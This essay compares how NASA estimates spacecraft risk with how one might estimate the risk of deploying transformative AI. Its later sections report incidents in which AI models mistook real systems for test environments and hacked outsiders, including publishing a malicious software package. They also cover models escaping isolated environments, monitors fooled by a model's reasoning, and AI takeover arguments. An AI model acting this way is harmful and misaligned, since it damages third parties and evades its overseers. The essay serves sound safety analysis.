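Dragon also had a dangerous fault that its successful first flight to the station in March 2019 did not reveal, so an estimate based only on its flights would have missed it. In April, a month after returning, the capsule exploded on a test stand as SpaceX prepared to fire its escape engines. Propellant had leaked through a valve into a high-pressure helium line. SpaceX replaced the valves with discs that seal the line until they burst.

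Starliner's first flight, in December 2019, exposed problems with its software. The capsule set its mission clock wrongly, fired its thrusters at the wrong time and used so much fuel that it could not reach the station. While it was in orbit, engineers found and corrected another error that could have made its discarded service module hit the capsule before re-entry. According to GAO's record of its recommendations, NASA had settled Boeing's loss-of-crew assessment in August 2019, before this flight, and documented that Starliner met the loss-of-crew requirement.

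### What followed the assessments

In 2026 the inspector general counted 12 completed crewed missions for Dragon, which had not lost a crew. The chance of 12 missions without a loss would be 96% if the risk on each mission were 1 in 276, and 67% if it were 1 in 30. The record is therefore only 1.4 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one.

Starliner carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024. NASA calculated that they faced a slightly lower risk than Dragon's first crew had. Helium leaked from the propulsion system, and five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station. The capsule docked, but NASA decided to return it without its crew. It landed safely in September, and Wilmore and Williams came home on a Dragon in March 2025, after nine months instead of the planned eight days or so.

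The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* reports that NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, partly because the rules for reporting mishaps were ambiguous. It also concludes that NASA was overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience and its use of parts that had flown before. NASA accepted unrealistic schedules and did not use its contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator, so it never fully analysed the failures in simulation.

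Nobody died, so the flight would count as safe in a tally of crew losses, but it is still evidence against the estimate of 1 in 295. Suppose that one in ten emergencies this serious would kill the crew. If the total risk were 1 in 295, such emergencies could happen on no more than about 1 flight in 30. If they happened on 1 flight in 3, the total risk would be at least 1 in 30. The emergency on the first crewed flight was about ten times as likely under the higher emergency rate as under the lower one. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and a different one would change the implied risk to the crew.

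A developer's experience and use of proven parts are normally good reasons to expect fewer failures. But the inspector general's finding suggests that they also made NASA less thorough in checking whether the new spacecraft worked, which is a reason for caution in giving a new vehicle credit for its developer's history.

Starliner was still uncertified in 2026. The inspector general expected certification in 2027 at the earliest, and NASA planned to test the changes made since 2024 on the next flight, which would carry only cargo.

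### Artemis and the Moon

Artemis is NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. Its first mission, Artemis I, sent an Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew in late 2022. Before the flight, NASA put the chance of losing Orion at 1 in 125, according to Wattles in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*.

Orion returned from Artemis I with cracks and divots in its heat shield. The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* gives NASA's explanation that the material was not porous enough, so gas built up inside as the shield heated, and the pressure cracked it. NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) listed the risks found on Artemis I among the problems to resolve before a crew flew. NASA decided to fly Artemis II with a similar shield on a steeper return path, to avoid the kind of heating that had caused the cracks. An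 independent review team accepted the plan, though some outside critics thought it inadequate.

NASA has set looser limits for the Moon landings. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* reports that the loss-of-crew threshold for the first two landings is 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission. That leaves about 1 in 120 for everything else, including launch and the return to Earth. If both missions carried the maximum risk of 1 in 30, the chance of losing at least one crew would be 6.6%. The same article gives the risk as 1 in 10 for Apollo landings and 1 in 70 for the Shuttle.

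One reason for accepting more risk is that NASA could not rescue astronauts stranded in space or on the lunar surface, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*. SpaceX's planned lander adds another danger because its cabin is about 115 feet above the ground and the crew can only get back up by lift.

The test flights planned for the landers will not cover some of these risks. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) explains that the uncrewed versions do not have to carry life-support equipment, airlocks or SpaceX's lift. They will also weigh less than the crewed versions and need less refuelling in space. SpaceX must show that its lander can take off from the Moon, but not that it can reach lunar orbit. NASA officials said they left out the life-support equipment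 after weighing risk, cost and schedule. But a successful test would not show how lunar dust affects that equipment or whether the lift works on a slope.

### The Artemis II briefing

On 12 March 2026, NASA finished its flight readiness review for Artemis II, which was to take four astronauts around the Moon. Reporters at the briefing asked repeatedly for the probability that something would go wrong. Lori Glaze, who was leading NASA's exploration programmes, said she would not give one. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said NASA had worked on loss-of-crew and loss-of-mission figures but added, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean".

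Honeycutt was cautious because SLS had flown only once, which left little data, and because he doubted how NASA's modelling ranked the risks. The modelling put micrometeoroids and orbital debris first, but he pointed out that the last two disasters, presumably Challenger and Columbia, had begun during launch.

That record is fairly weak evidence against the ranking. The 2009 Shuttle assessment put the debris risk at 1 in 277 per flight, and at that rate there would have been a 61% chance of no loss from debris in all 135 Shuttle flights. Honeycutt's point is stronger as a criticism of the other estimates, since a risk can rank first because analysts underestimated the ones below it, as they did with the causes of both accidents.

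Honeycutt said that new rockets succeed on about half of their first flights, and that a crewed programme that launches regularly might expect a failure rate of about 1 in 50 by its second or third flight. He placed Artemis II between the two. The first figure is too pessimistic historically, because Yoo and Kim found that 72% of new rocket families succeeded on their first launch. The second is optimistic by the same record, in which 19% of second flights failed, although few of those rockets had the resources of a crewed programme. Both of his figures also refer to a mission going as planned, and a crew can survive a failed mission.

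Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and returned its crew safely. This hardly narrows the range. If the risk of losing the crew was 1 in 50, the chance of a safe return was 98%, and if it was 1 in 10, the chance was 90%. The result therefore favours the lower risk by a factor of

0.98/0.90 = 1.09

Someone who thought the two risks equally likely before launch should give the lower one a probability of 52% after the capsule's safe return. It would take 28 safe flights in a row to favour the lower risk by ten to one, if the risk did not change between flights. A loss would have favoured the higher risk by five to one. Engineers can learn much more from the condition of the heat shield than from the capsule's return, as they did after Artemis I.

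### Whether to publish the numbers

One argument against publishing the numbers is that people misread them, and coverage of the briefing supports this. Scientific American's *NASA says teams are ‘go’ for fresh Artemis II moon launch attempt* reported that the chance of the mission going exactly to plan was a little better than a coin toss. But Honeycutt had used the coin toss to describe new rockets in general, and the same article quotes him as saying that Artemis II was in a much better position. Wall described the inspector general's threshold of 1 in 30 as an estimate of the risk and called it consistent with Honeycutt's range. However, the threshold was for the loss of a crew on a landing mission, while Honeycutt was talking about whether a flight around the Moon would go as planned.

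A published figure can also look more certain than it is, as the early Shuttle estimates did. Once a number is public, officials may feel pressure to defend it or to choose assumptions that keep it below the limit.

Withholding the official figure, however, did not keep numbers out of the news. Reporters used Honeycutt's improvised comparisons and the inspector general's limits for a different mission, and readers could not tell how either related to Artemis II. Outsiders can also check a published estimate. For example, they can compare the figure of 1 in 125 for Artemis I with the heat shield damage and ask whether analysts had included that kind of failure. The crew and the public paying for the flight have an interest in knowing what risk NASA thinks it is taking.

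Dragon and Starliner became safer because engineers had to calculate the risks and reduce the largest ones, and NASA could do that without publishing the results. Publication adds a check on NASA's own judgement, which matters most when managers are confident, as they were about the Shuttle before Challenger.

Most of the objections apply to a number given on its own, and NASA could answer them by stating what the number covers and how uncertain it is. Even a rough estimate for the launch of Artemis II can include both. In Cross and Vesely's example, a new rocket has a 7% chance of failure after one successful flight. If the capsule saves the crew in 80% to 90% of launch failures, as Everett and Dezfuli assumed for Falcon 9, the risk of losing the crew during launch is between 1 in 71 and 1 in 143. SLS uses engines and boosters derived from the Shuttle's, which should make it safer than the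 rocket in the example, but the gap of more than three years between flights could make it less safe. The estimate leaves out the rest of the mission, including re-entry behind a heat shield of the same type that cracked on the previous flight.

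## Whether the reasoning carries over to a first deployment of transformative AI

The launch estimate for Artemis II combined the record of other new rockets, one flight of the rocket itself and the chance that the crew survives a failure. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a transformative AI system, meaning one able to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would want a similar figure. The argument that they could have one needs five premises:

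1. The deployment belongs to a class of past first uses, whose record can supply a prior.
2. Tests sample the conditions of use.
3. The system does not behave differently because someone is testing it.
4. People can survive early failures and learn from them.
5. People can define success and observe whether it has happened.

If all five premises hold, developers can at least put a bound on the chance that the deployment goes well. None of the premises is exactly true of rockets either, and if one fails, developers lose only some of the methods. Without a reference class, for example, they could still run demonstration tests, but they could not count successes in those tests without a definition of success.

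### A class of past first uses

The choice of class moved the estimated failure rate of one imaginary newcomer from 10% to 73%, even though every class consisted of rockets. The candidate classes for transformative AI have much less in common. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) compares superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, with a lost Mars probe, the Chernobyl reactor and France's defences in 1940. Superintelligence is a narrower category than transformative AI.

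An analyst could instead count earlier AI models as trials, since none has caused a global catastrophe. If developers have released 100 of them, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 102 chance of causing a catastrophe. But a model too weak to cause a catastrophe would not have caused one even if it were unsafe, so its release hardly counts as a trial. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much weight each release gets. With a weight of 0.05, the 100 releases count as five successes and the risk is 1 in 7. If the weight is zero, the estimate returns to the uniform prior's 1 in 2.

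Under the FAA's draft circular, a rocket's past flights lose relevance after a meaningful change in size, a design change that significantly raises performance, or a switch from piloted to autonomous control. A new generation of AI models usually takes more computing power to train, performs better and works for longer without supervision, so by these criteria it would count as a new vehicle. A small update to an existing model looks more like a refinement to guidance software, which the FAA treats as a minor change.

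For AI, however, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on safety. In comparisons published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs of a simulated hacking exercise. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%, although the version number changed only slightly. In simulated tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its test environment, attempts fell from 59% of runs to zero. Anthropic warns that its automated tester provokes bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, and it has reservations about the exact ranking of models. But differences this large would justify restarting the count even for a minor version, and then no version would build up much of a record.

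Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend), expects the changes to be more gradual. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that developers will keep training systems as capability rises, so no version has to cope with a sudden large jump. Each version's record is then good evidence about the next version, but weaker evidence about much later ones. If a record loses 10% of its weight as evidence with each new version, it keeps only about 35% after ten versions. Gradual progress therefore helps an analyst who updates the estimate at every step more than one who wants to forecast the transformative system now.

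Some of the FAA's criteria concern the developer rather than the vehicle, including the independence and authority of its safety staff, its audits, its staff turnover and its safety culture. An analyst could use these to compare AI companies with past builders of dangerous systems, even if the technology has no precedent. Yudkowsky thinks AI companies would compare badly, because he considers NASA's engineers far more careful than any AI company's executives.

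### Tests and the conditions of use

Engineers understand the physics of spaceflight well enough to reproduce many of its conditions on the ground, but not all of them. NASA launched Mars Observer in 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines over 11 months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky points out that time in a vacuum chamber would not have reproduced the effects of those 11 months in zero gravity.

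AI developers often miss simpler differences between tests and use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which helps only after the doctor has diagnosed it. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected people to continue past a few turns.

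More testing could have caught both faults. Yudkowsky's main objection is that no amount of testing can reproduce the conditions of deployment, because people can safely experiment only on systems that could not kill everyone if the experiment went wrong. A system that reasons correctly will know that it cannot yet kill everyone, and it may act differently once it can. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion.

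The objection applies to systems that plan and could gain by waiting. For a tool like Epic's, the usual remedy of testing in real hospitals is enough. For more capable systems, the strength of the objection depends on whether their behaviour changes with how they view their situation.

### Models that took the real world for a simulation

Unlike a valve, an AI model can behave differently when it is told that it is being tested, as four incidents in 2026 show. Anthropic was running cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden text. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open. In seven runs, four Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders.

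Mythos 5 went furthest. It tried to get money for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address, then found a free disposable email service instead. It used the address to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

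Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. Six weeks later, Anthropic had changed its view. Researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript with edited evidence. Making the surroundings look more real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had read the evidence selectively, in ways that favoured continuing.

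In one of the other cases, an unreleased research model ran many checks on the internet connection and wrongly concluded that it had reached a replica of the whole internet. It stopped its attack when it realised the mistake. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack because the company shared the fictional target's name. The incidents are good evidence that a model can treat a real situation as a test. They do little to show that models were pretending to be safe, because Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task in any of them.

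This makes test results hard to interpret. Suppose a model acts harmfully half the time when it classifies its surroundings as simulated, and never otherwise. If it classifies 60% of tests and 1% of real situations as simulated, it will act harmfully in 30% of tests but only 0.5% of real uses. If it instead classifies 60% of real situations as simulated, the test results will be the same, but it will act harmfully in 30% of real uses. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated, so its 33% rate could mean either a serious danger or a small one.

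The error can also go the other way, since models may recognise an evaluation and behave better during it.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can work on, with AI's help, before and after release. Christiano likewise thinks researchers can study it in weaker models before it becomes dangerous. The 2026 investigation gives both views some support, because researchers learned a good deal about why the models acted as they did. But they learned it after the misbehaviour, and Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of anything this severe.

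### Advantages over a rocket as a test object

The investigation was possible because an AI model is in several ways much easier to test than a rocket. Trials are easy to repeat, and Anthropic ran its simulated hacking exercise 150 times, more often than most rockets ever fly. Copies of a model are exact, so no single copy has a defect like the bad steel in one Falcon 9 strut, but every copy shares the same faults.

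Testers can also rerun a model from a chosen moment, whereas engineers cannot replay a launch to find out how lucky a near miss was. The research model that stopped its attack carried on in most of the reruns, so its stopping was partly luck and is less reassuring than it first appears.

Researchers can also measure the internal activity that produces a model's answers. These measurements gave weak but useful evidence that what Mythos 5 wrote was sometimes more confident than its internal state.

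Finally, AI developers can go back to an earlier version of a model, or to an earlier point in its training, and change one thing, whereas rocket engineers can only guess how a programme would have gone with one decision reversed. Anthropic left some exercises on respecting boundaries out of the training of the final Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It later returned to a point midway through training and continued with a broader set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the retrained one. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

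Trials that are easy to repeat do not necessarily cover varied conditions. The test behind those scores used 12 scenarios, each run five times. If a model passed all 60 runs and they were independent, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be about 5%. If the result depended only on the scenario, the 60 runs would count as only 12 independent trials, and the limit would be 22%.

The incidents show how much the choice of test conditions matters. Six of the seven runs turned up in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of 1 in 23,500. A test of 300 exercises drawn at random from that set would have only about a 1.3% chance of including one of the six. Yet when Anthropic simulated the main conditions, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in most runs. The failure was rare because its conditions were rare, and testers could have found it with few runs, but nobody had thought of an exercise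 that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real.

### One critical attempt

A rocket programme can usually survive an early failure, as SpaceX did with Falcon 1. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity would not survive an early failure with superintelligence. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their central claim that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds it with anything like current methods and understanding. They compare alignment to building a space probe that nobody can repair after launch.

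In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky develops the comparison with the Viking 1 lander, which NASA designed to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, six years after the landing on Mars, engineers sent an update to protect the lander's ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Engineers could fix an error only if it left the lander able to receive updates. Yudkowsky sees the same weakness in plans to correct a superintelligent system after deployment, since the system might prevent the correction.

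After losing Viking 1, NASA went on to build other probes. Yudkowsky accepts that superintelligence differs in this respect, and thinks the difference makes the problem worse, because nobody would be left to try again after a failure. He argues that people will have to move from failures they can learn from to a system whose failure would kill them, and that earlier experiments can be useful but will not teach them enough. A comment under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* adds that even if this move is gradual, people will still have to generalise from the earlier systems to the later one.

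Christiano agrees that there will be a first critical attempt but disagrees about how much people can learn before it. He expects experiments on weaker systems to give a lot of feedback, and AI to speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

In terms of the formula for reliability growth before a first flight, much of this dispute is about g, the share of the risk that tests can expose. Testing cannot remove the rest, so raising g from 0.5 to 0.99 would reduce the lowest achievable risk by a factor of fifty. Yudkowsky in effect argues that g is low, because the step to superintelligence changes far more than the step from a NASA test chamber to space. Christiano's view implies a much higher g.

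Neither of them measures g, but developers could estimate it roughly by checking how well tests of each model predicted its later failures. Anthropic's record on the 2026 incidents is mixed. Earlier tests had found milder forms of the same behaviour, including a model that reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business exercise, but they did not show how severe it could become. Benjamin and colleagues would call this an underappreciated risk rather than an unknown one.

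There may also be more than one critical attempt. A reply under Yudkowsky's essay describes a series of capability levels, each with some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe that is lower if people have prepared well with weaker systems. Ten levels with a 2% risk each would give a total risk of about 18%. This version is easier to combine with the methods used for rockets, because surviving each level provides some evidence about the next.

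The space probe comparison does not by itself support near-certain disaster, since Yudkowsky writes that probes succeed more often than not. His much higher estimate of failure for AI also depends on the claim that people understand the inside of an AI model far less well than NASA understood its spacecraft. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects odds above 98%. A Lawfare review argues that the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is unproven, partly because the book leaves open what will happen before the first superhuman system. Christiano disagrees with the thesis on the same point.

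A rocket that explodes earns its builder nothing, so the builder has to fix it. But Christiano thinks companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures may not force them to solve it in time.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI gradually, which would let them keep learning. They argue that a system will have to prove reliable in less critical decisions before anyone trusts it with consequential ones. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly, developers would redesign it long before it controlled a factory. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much each round of testing could expand. Cruise expanded more aggressively than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

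Their argument leaves out military AI, and they concede that a very powerful company could cause great damage before it faced consequences in the market. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the main forecast, arguing that advanced AI will not spread slowly and that controlling it without aligning it will not be enough.

The 2026 incidents are evidence for both sides. The harm was limited, and Anthropic changed its tests, monitoring and training afterwards, which is how learning from early failures should work. But the models entered outside systems during testing, before any customer had decided to trust them, and cautious adoption cannot protect against a failure at that stage.

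### Deciding what counts as success

A launch has a planned orbit and a clear end, so most failures are obvious within hours. But Shuttle flights with leaking booster seals counted as successes until Challenger. The FAA's circular reduces this problem by allowing partial scores. If a fuel leak causes the loss of a booster after landing, but could have destroyed it during either of two earlier burns, the operator may score half a failure for each burn.

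AI developers could score near misses in a similar way, with better data. Instead of the score of a half that the FAA suggests, they could use the share of reruns in which the model goes on to do harm. They would still have to agree on what harm is. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where people can usually trace a crash to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still disagree about whether recommendation algorithms caused the harms critics blame on them. A transformative system would probably have some effects that people can trace to it and others whose cause is disputed.

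A deployment also has no moment equivalent to reaching orbit, when it can be judged a success. A year without disaster is weak evidence that a system is safe, because the system might behave well only until it has more power. An estimate therefore needs to state the period it covers as well as the outcome.

Developers also have to notice the failures. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Outsiders may learn of such events even later, or never. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns of gaps in the duty to report them and cites a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal as one example.

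A narrower definition of success, such as "the system did not enter any computer without permission", avoids some of these problems. Evaluators can mostly check it using logs, whereas "the deployment goes well" is hard to score.

### Failures that stay contained

Rockets often fail on their first flight, yet they rarely hurt the public. Launch sites send them over water or empty land, and a safety system can end the flight of one that strays. The risk to the public has the same form as the risk to a crew:

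P(public harm) = P(failure) × P(not contained, given failure)

If 28% of first flights fail and precautions contain 99.9% of those failures (an invented figure), about 1 first flight in 3,600 harms someone. In this example, a launch can be safe for bystanders even though the rocket might not work. For AI too, it may be more useful to estimate the chance that a failure stays contained than the chance that the system works.

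In one FAA example, an operator is unsure whether a rocket is more likely to fail during its first or second stage. The operator should assume that 60% of failures happen during the stage that exposes more people to debris, which is the first for launches from Vandenberg in California and the second for launches from Cape Canaveral. A cautious AI developer who does not know when a system is most likely to fail could likewise assume that it will be when the system can reach the most people.

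Unlike a stray rocket, an AI system may look for a way around the safety system. According to Anthropic's July account, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. In Anthropic's own incidents the barrier was missing, and the company believes proper isolation would have prevented them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further case, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions there.

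Anthropic later checked whether safeguards that were not running during its exercises would have stopped three of the incidents.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks hacking | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Check on each action before the model takes it | 66% of actions blocked | 7% blocked | 55% blocked |
| Review of transcripts afterwards | Missed; about 1% of actions flagged | Caught | Caught; about 50% of actions flagged during the attack |

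The transcript review missed the worst incident because the monitor relied on the model's mistaken reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Because the same reasoning misled both the model and its monitor, this was a common-cause failure, and multiplying the miss rates of several safeguards would understate the risk. Newer monitors, which can stop a model while it is acting, caught these behaviours reliably, but Anthropic had built them to detect this kind of escape.

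Defences outside the AI system share fewer of its weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend relying mainly on these, for example by securing important infrastructure and limiting what each program can access. Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues for more of this resilience instead of extraordinary restrictions on AI. This approach resembles keeping people out from under a rocket's path, except that much of the world's software is already exposed through its connection to the internet.

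Containment is easier to test than good behaviour, because testers can use a model that they know will misbehave. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how it was scored. That version attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's ordinary models did so. If barriers stopped such a model in all of 299 independent escape attempts, testers could be 95% confident that the barriers were at least 99% effective against it. But a more capable model might find a way out that this one could not. A transformative system also has to act on much of the economy, so its developers would have to lift some of the barriers before the deployment whose risk they wanted to estimate.

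## Attempts to put numbers on AI failure before deployment

A containment test measures how well one barrier contains one model. Researchers have also tried to estimate larger parts of the risk from AI, using calculation, testing and certification much as rocket engineers do.

### A chain of six probabilities

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects. His report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplies the probabilities of six steps, each conditional on the steps before it.

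| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
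| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. His method multiplies the probabilities of six steps, so fairly small changes to each probability have a large combined effect. Probabilities of 80%, 90%, 60%, 80%, 60% and 95% give a result of 20%, while 50%, 70%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 90% give 0.6%.

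The calculation resembles a single path through a PRA, but a PRA takes many of its probabilities from the records of parts, and Carlsmith had to use his own judgement for all six. The result also depends on the number of steps, which the analyst chooses. Someone who gives every step 80% gets 26% from six steps and 7% from twelve. Other routes to disaster would add to the total. The calculation estimates what will happen to the world over half a century, so it gives no figure for any particular deployment. The method's main benefit is that two people who disagree about the answer can find out which step they disagree about.

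### Risk assessment without a parts list

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for assessing a particular AI system. The paper explains why an ordinary fault tree works poorly for AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known functions. Developers also change the network through further training, and an advanced system might fail in ways its designers never listed.

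"Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI" describes a method that starts with a list of the system's "aspects", such as its capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use. Assessors trace how each aspect could harm society and record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. To judge the risk that a system gains access to private data, for example, they would combine a list of possible attacks with test results showing which ones work. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

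Broad probability bands suit the quality of the evidence, but the uncertainty grows when assessors multiply the probabilities of successive steps. If a path to harm has four steps, and the band for each step's probability spans a factor of ten, the 90% range for the whole path spans a factor of about 80. This assumes that the errors are independent and that every value in a band is equally likely on a logarithmic scale. Assessors could then distinguish a risk of 1 in 10 from one of 1 in 10,000, but would struggle to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000.

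Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend an ample buffer for unforeseen risks. Benjamin and colleagues could base their margins for launchers on decades of failures, but AI has no comparable record of catastrophes to help set the size of the buffer.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Test sets for language models usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while widely used models answer billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in the test can therefore happen often in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict such failures from small tests.

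One method of estimating AI failure before deployment uses the fact that a model can give different answers to the same query. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get safe answers in a test even though one has a 1 in 100 chance of a harmful answer and the other 1 in a billion. Measuring this probability can reveal a near miss that a pass-or-fail result would hide, just as measuring how deeply hot gas eroded an O-ring can.

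The forecast concerns the worst queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

They estimate C and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then extend the curve. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. The logarithm of this probability shrinks in size by a third for each tenfold increase in queries, so the curve predicts about 1 in 460 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

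In the main experiments, the researchers generated queries asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They compared each forecast with the result from a much larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, the figure was 72%. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they make a model look safer than it is. The researchers' forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries.

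Jones and colleagues also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, of the kind a business might give a model, and asked multiple-choice questions under each. Their forecasts of the worst case were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But where no instructions in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than not, the errors were 14 points for their method and 18 for the simpler one. Its advantage was therefore smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it can act.

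The largest deployments in these experiments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues think the curve could extend much further, to the billions of queries that nobody can test directly. That would mean extrapolating a thousand times further than they checked, and in one of their applications the forecasts became more biased the further they extrapolated. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. The method therefore addresses the larger number of uses in deployment, but not the second of the five premises, that tests sample the conditions of use.

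### Estimating one in a billion

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on a simpler problem whose answer they could measure. For each of three small language models, they chose outputs that the model produced on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion random inputs. They had measured these rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs of each type through each model. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few to see most of these outputs even once.

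The methods that worked best used importance sampling, which picks inputs likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for the bias this introduces. Suppose an output occurs on 1 input in a million, and a tester makes the inputs that trigger it 10,000 times as common in the sample. About 655 of the 65,536 runs will then produce it. Counting each as one ten-thousandth of an occurrence gives the right rate. Ordinary sampling would probably have found none.

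This works only if the tester can find inputs that trigger the behaviour, so Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activity. One method splits each recorded pattern of activity into two parts and recombines parts from different runs, so that 65,536 runs could supply over 4 billion artificial patterns. It did better than ordinary sampling but generally worse than importance sampling. It assumes that the two parts vary independently, the same kind of assumption that made redundant software look too reliable.

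Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by its ratio to the truth. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high receives a penalty of 1.4. Ordinary squared error would hardly distinguish an estimate of 1 in a billion from one of 1 in a million, although the second implies a thousand times as many failures.

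*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so its estimate is zero. The method that recombines internal activity tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because uncorrelated parts of that activity can still depend on each other. The paper introduces a new family of scoring rules and estimates a rare event's probability by breaking the event into a series of less rare ones.

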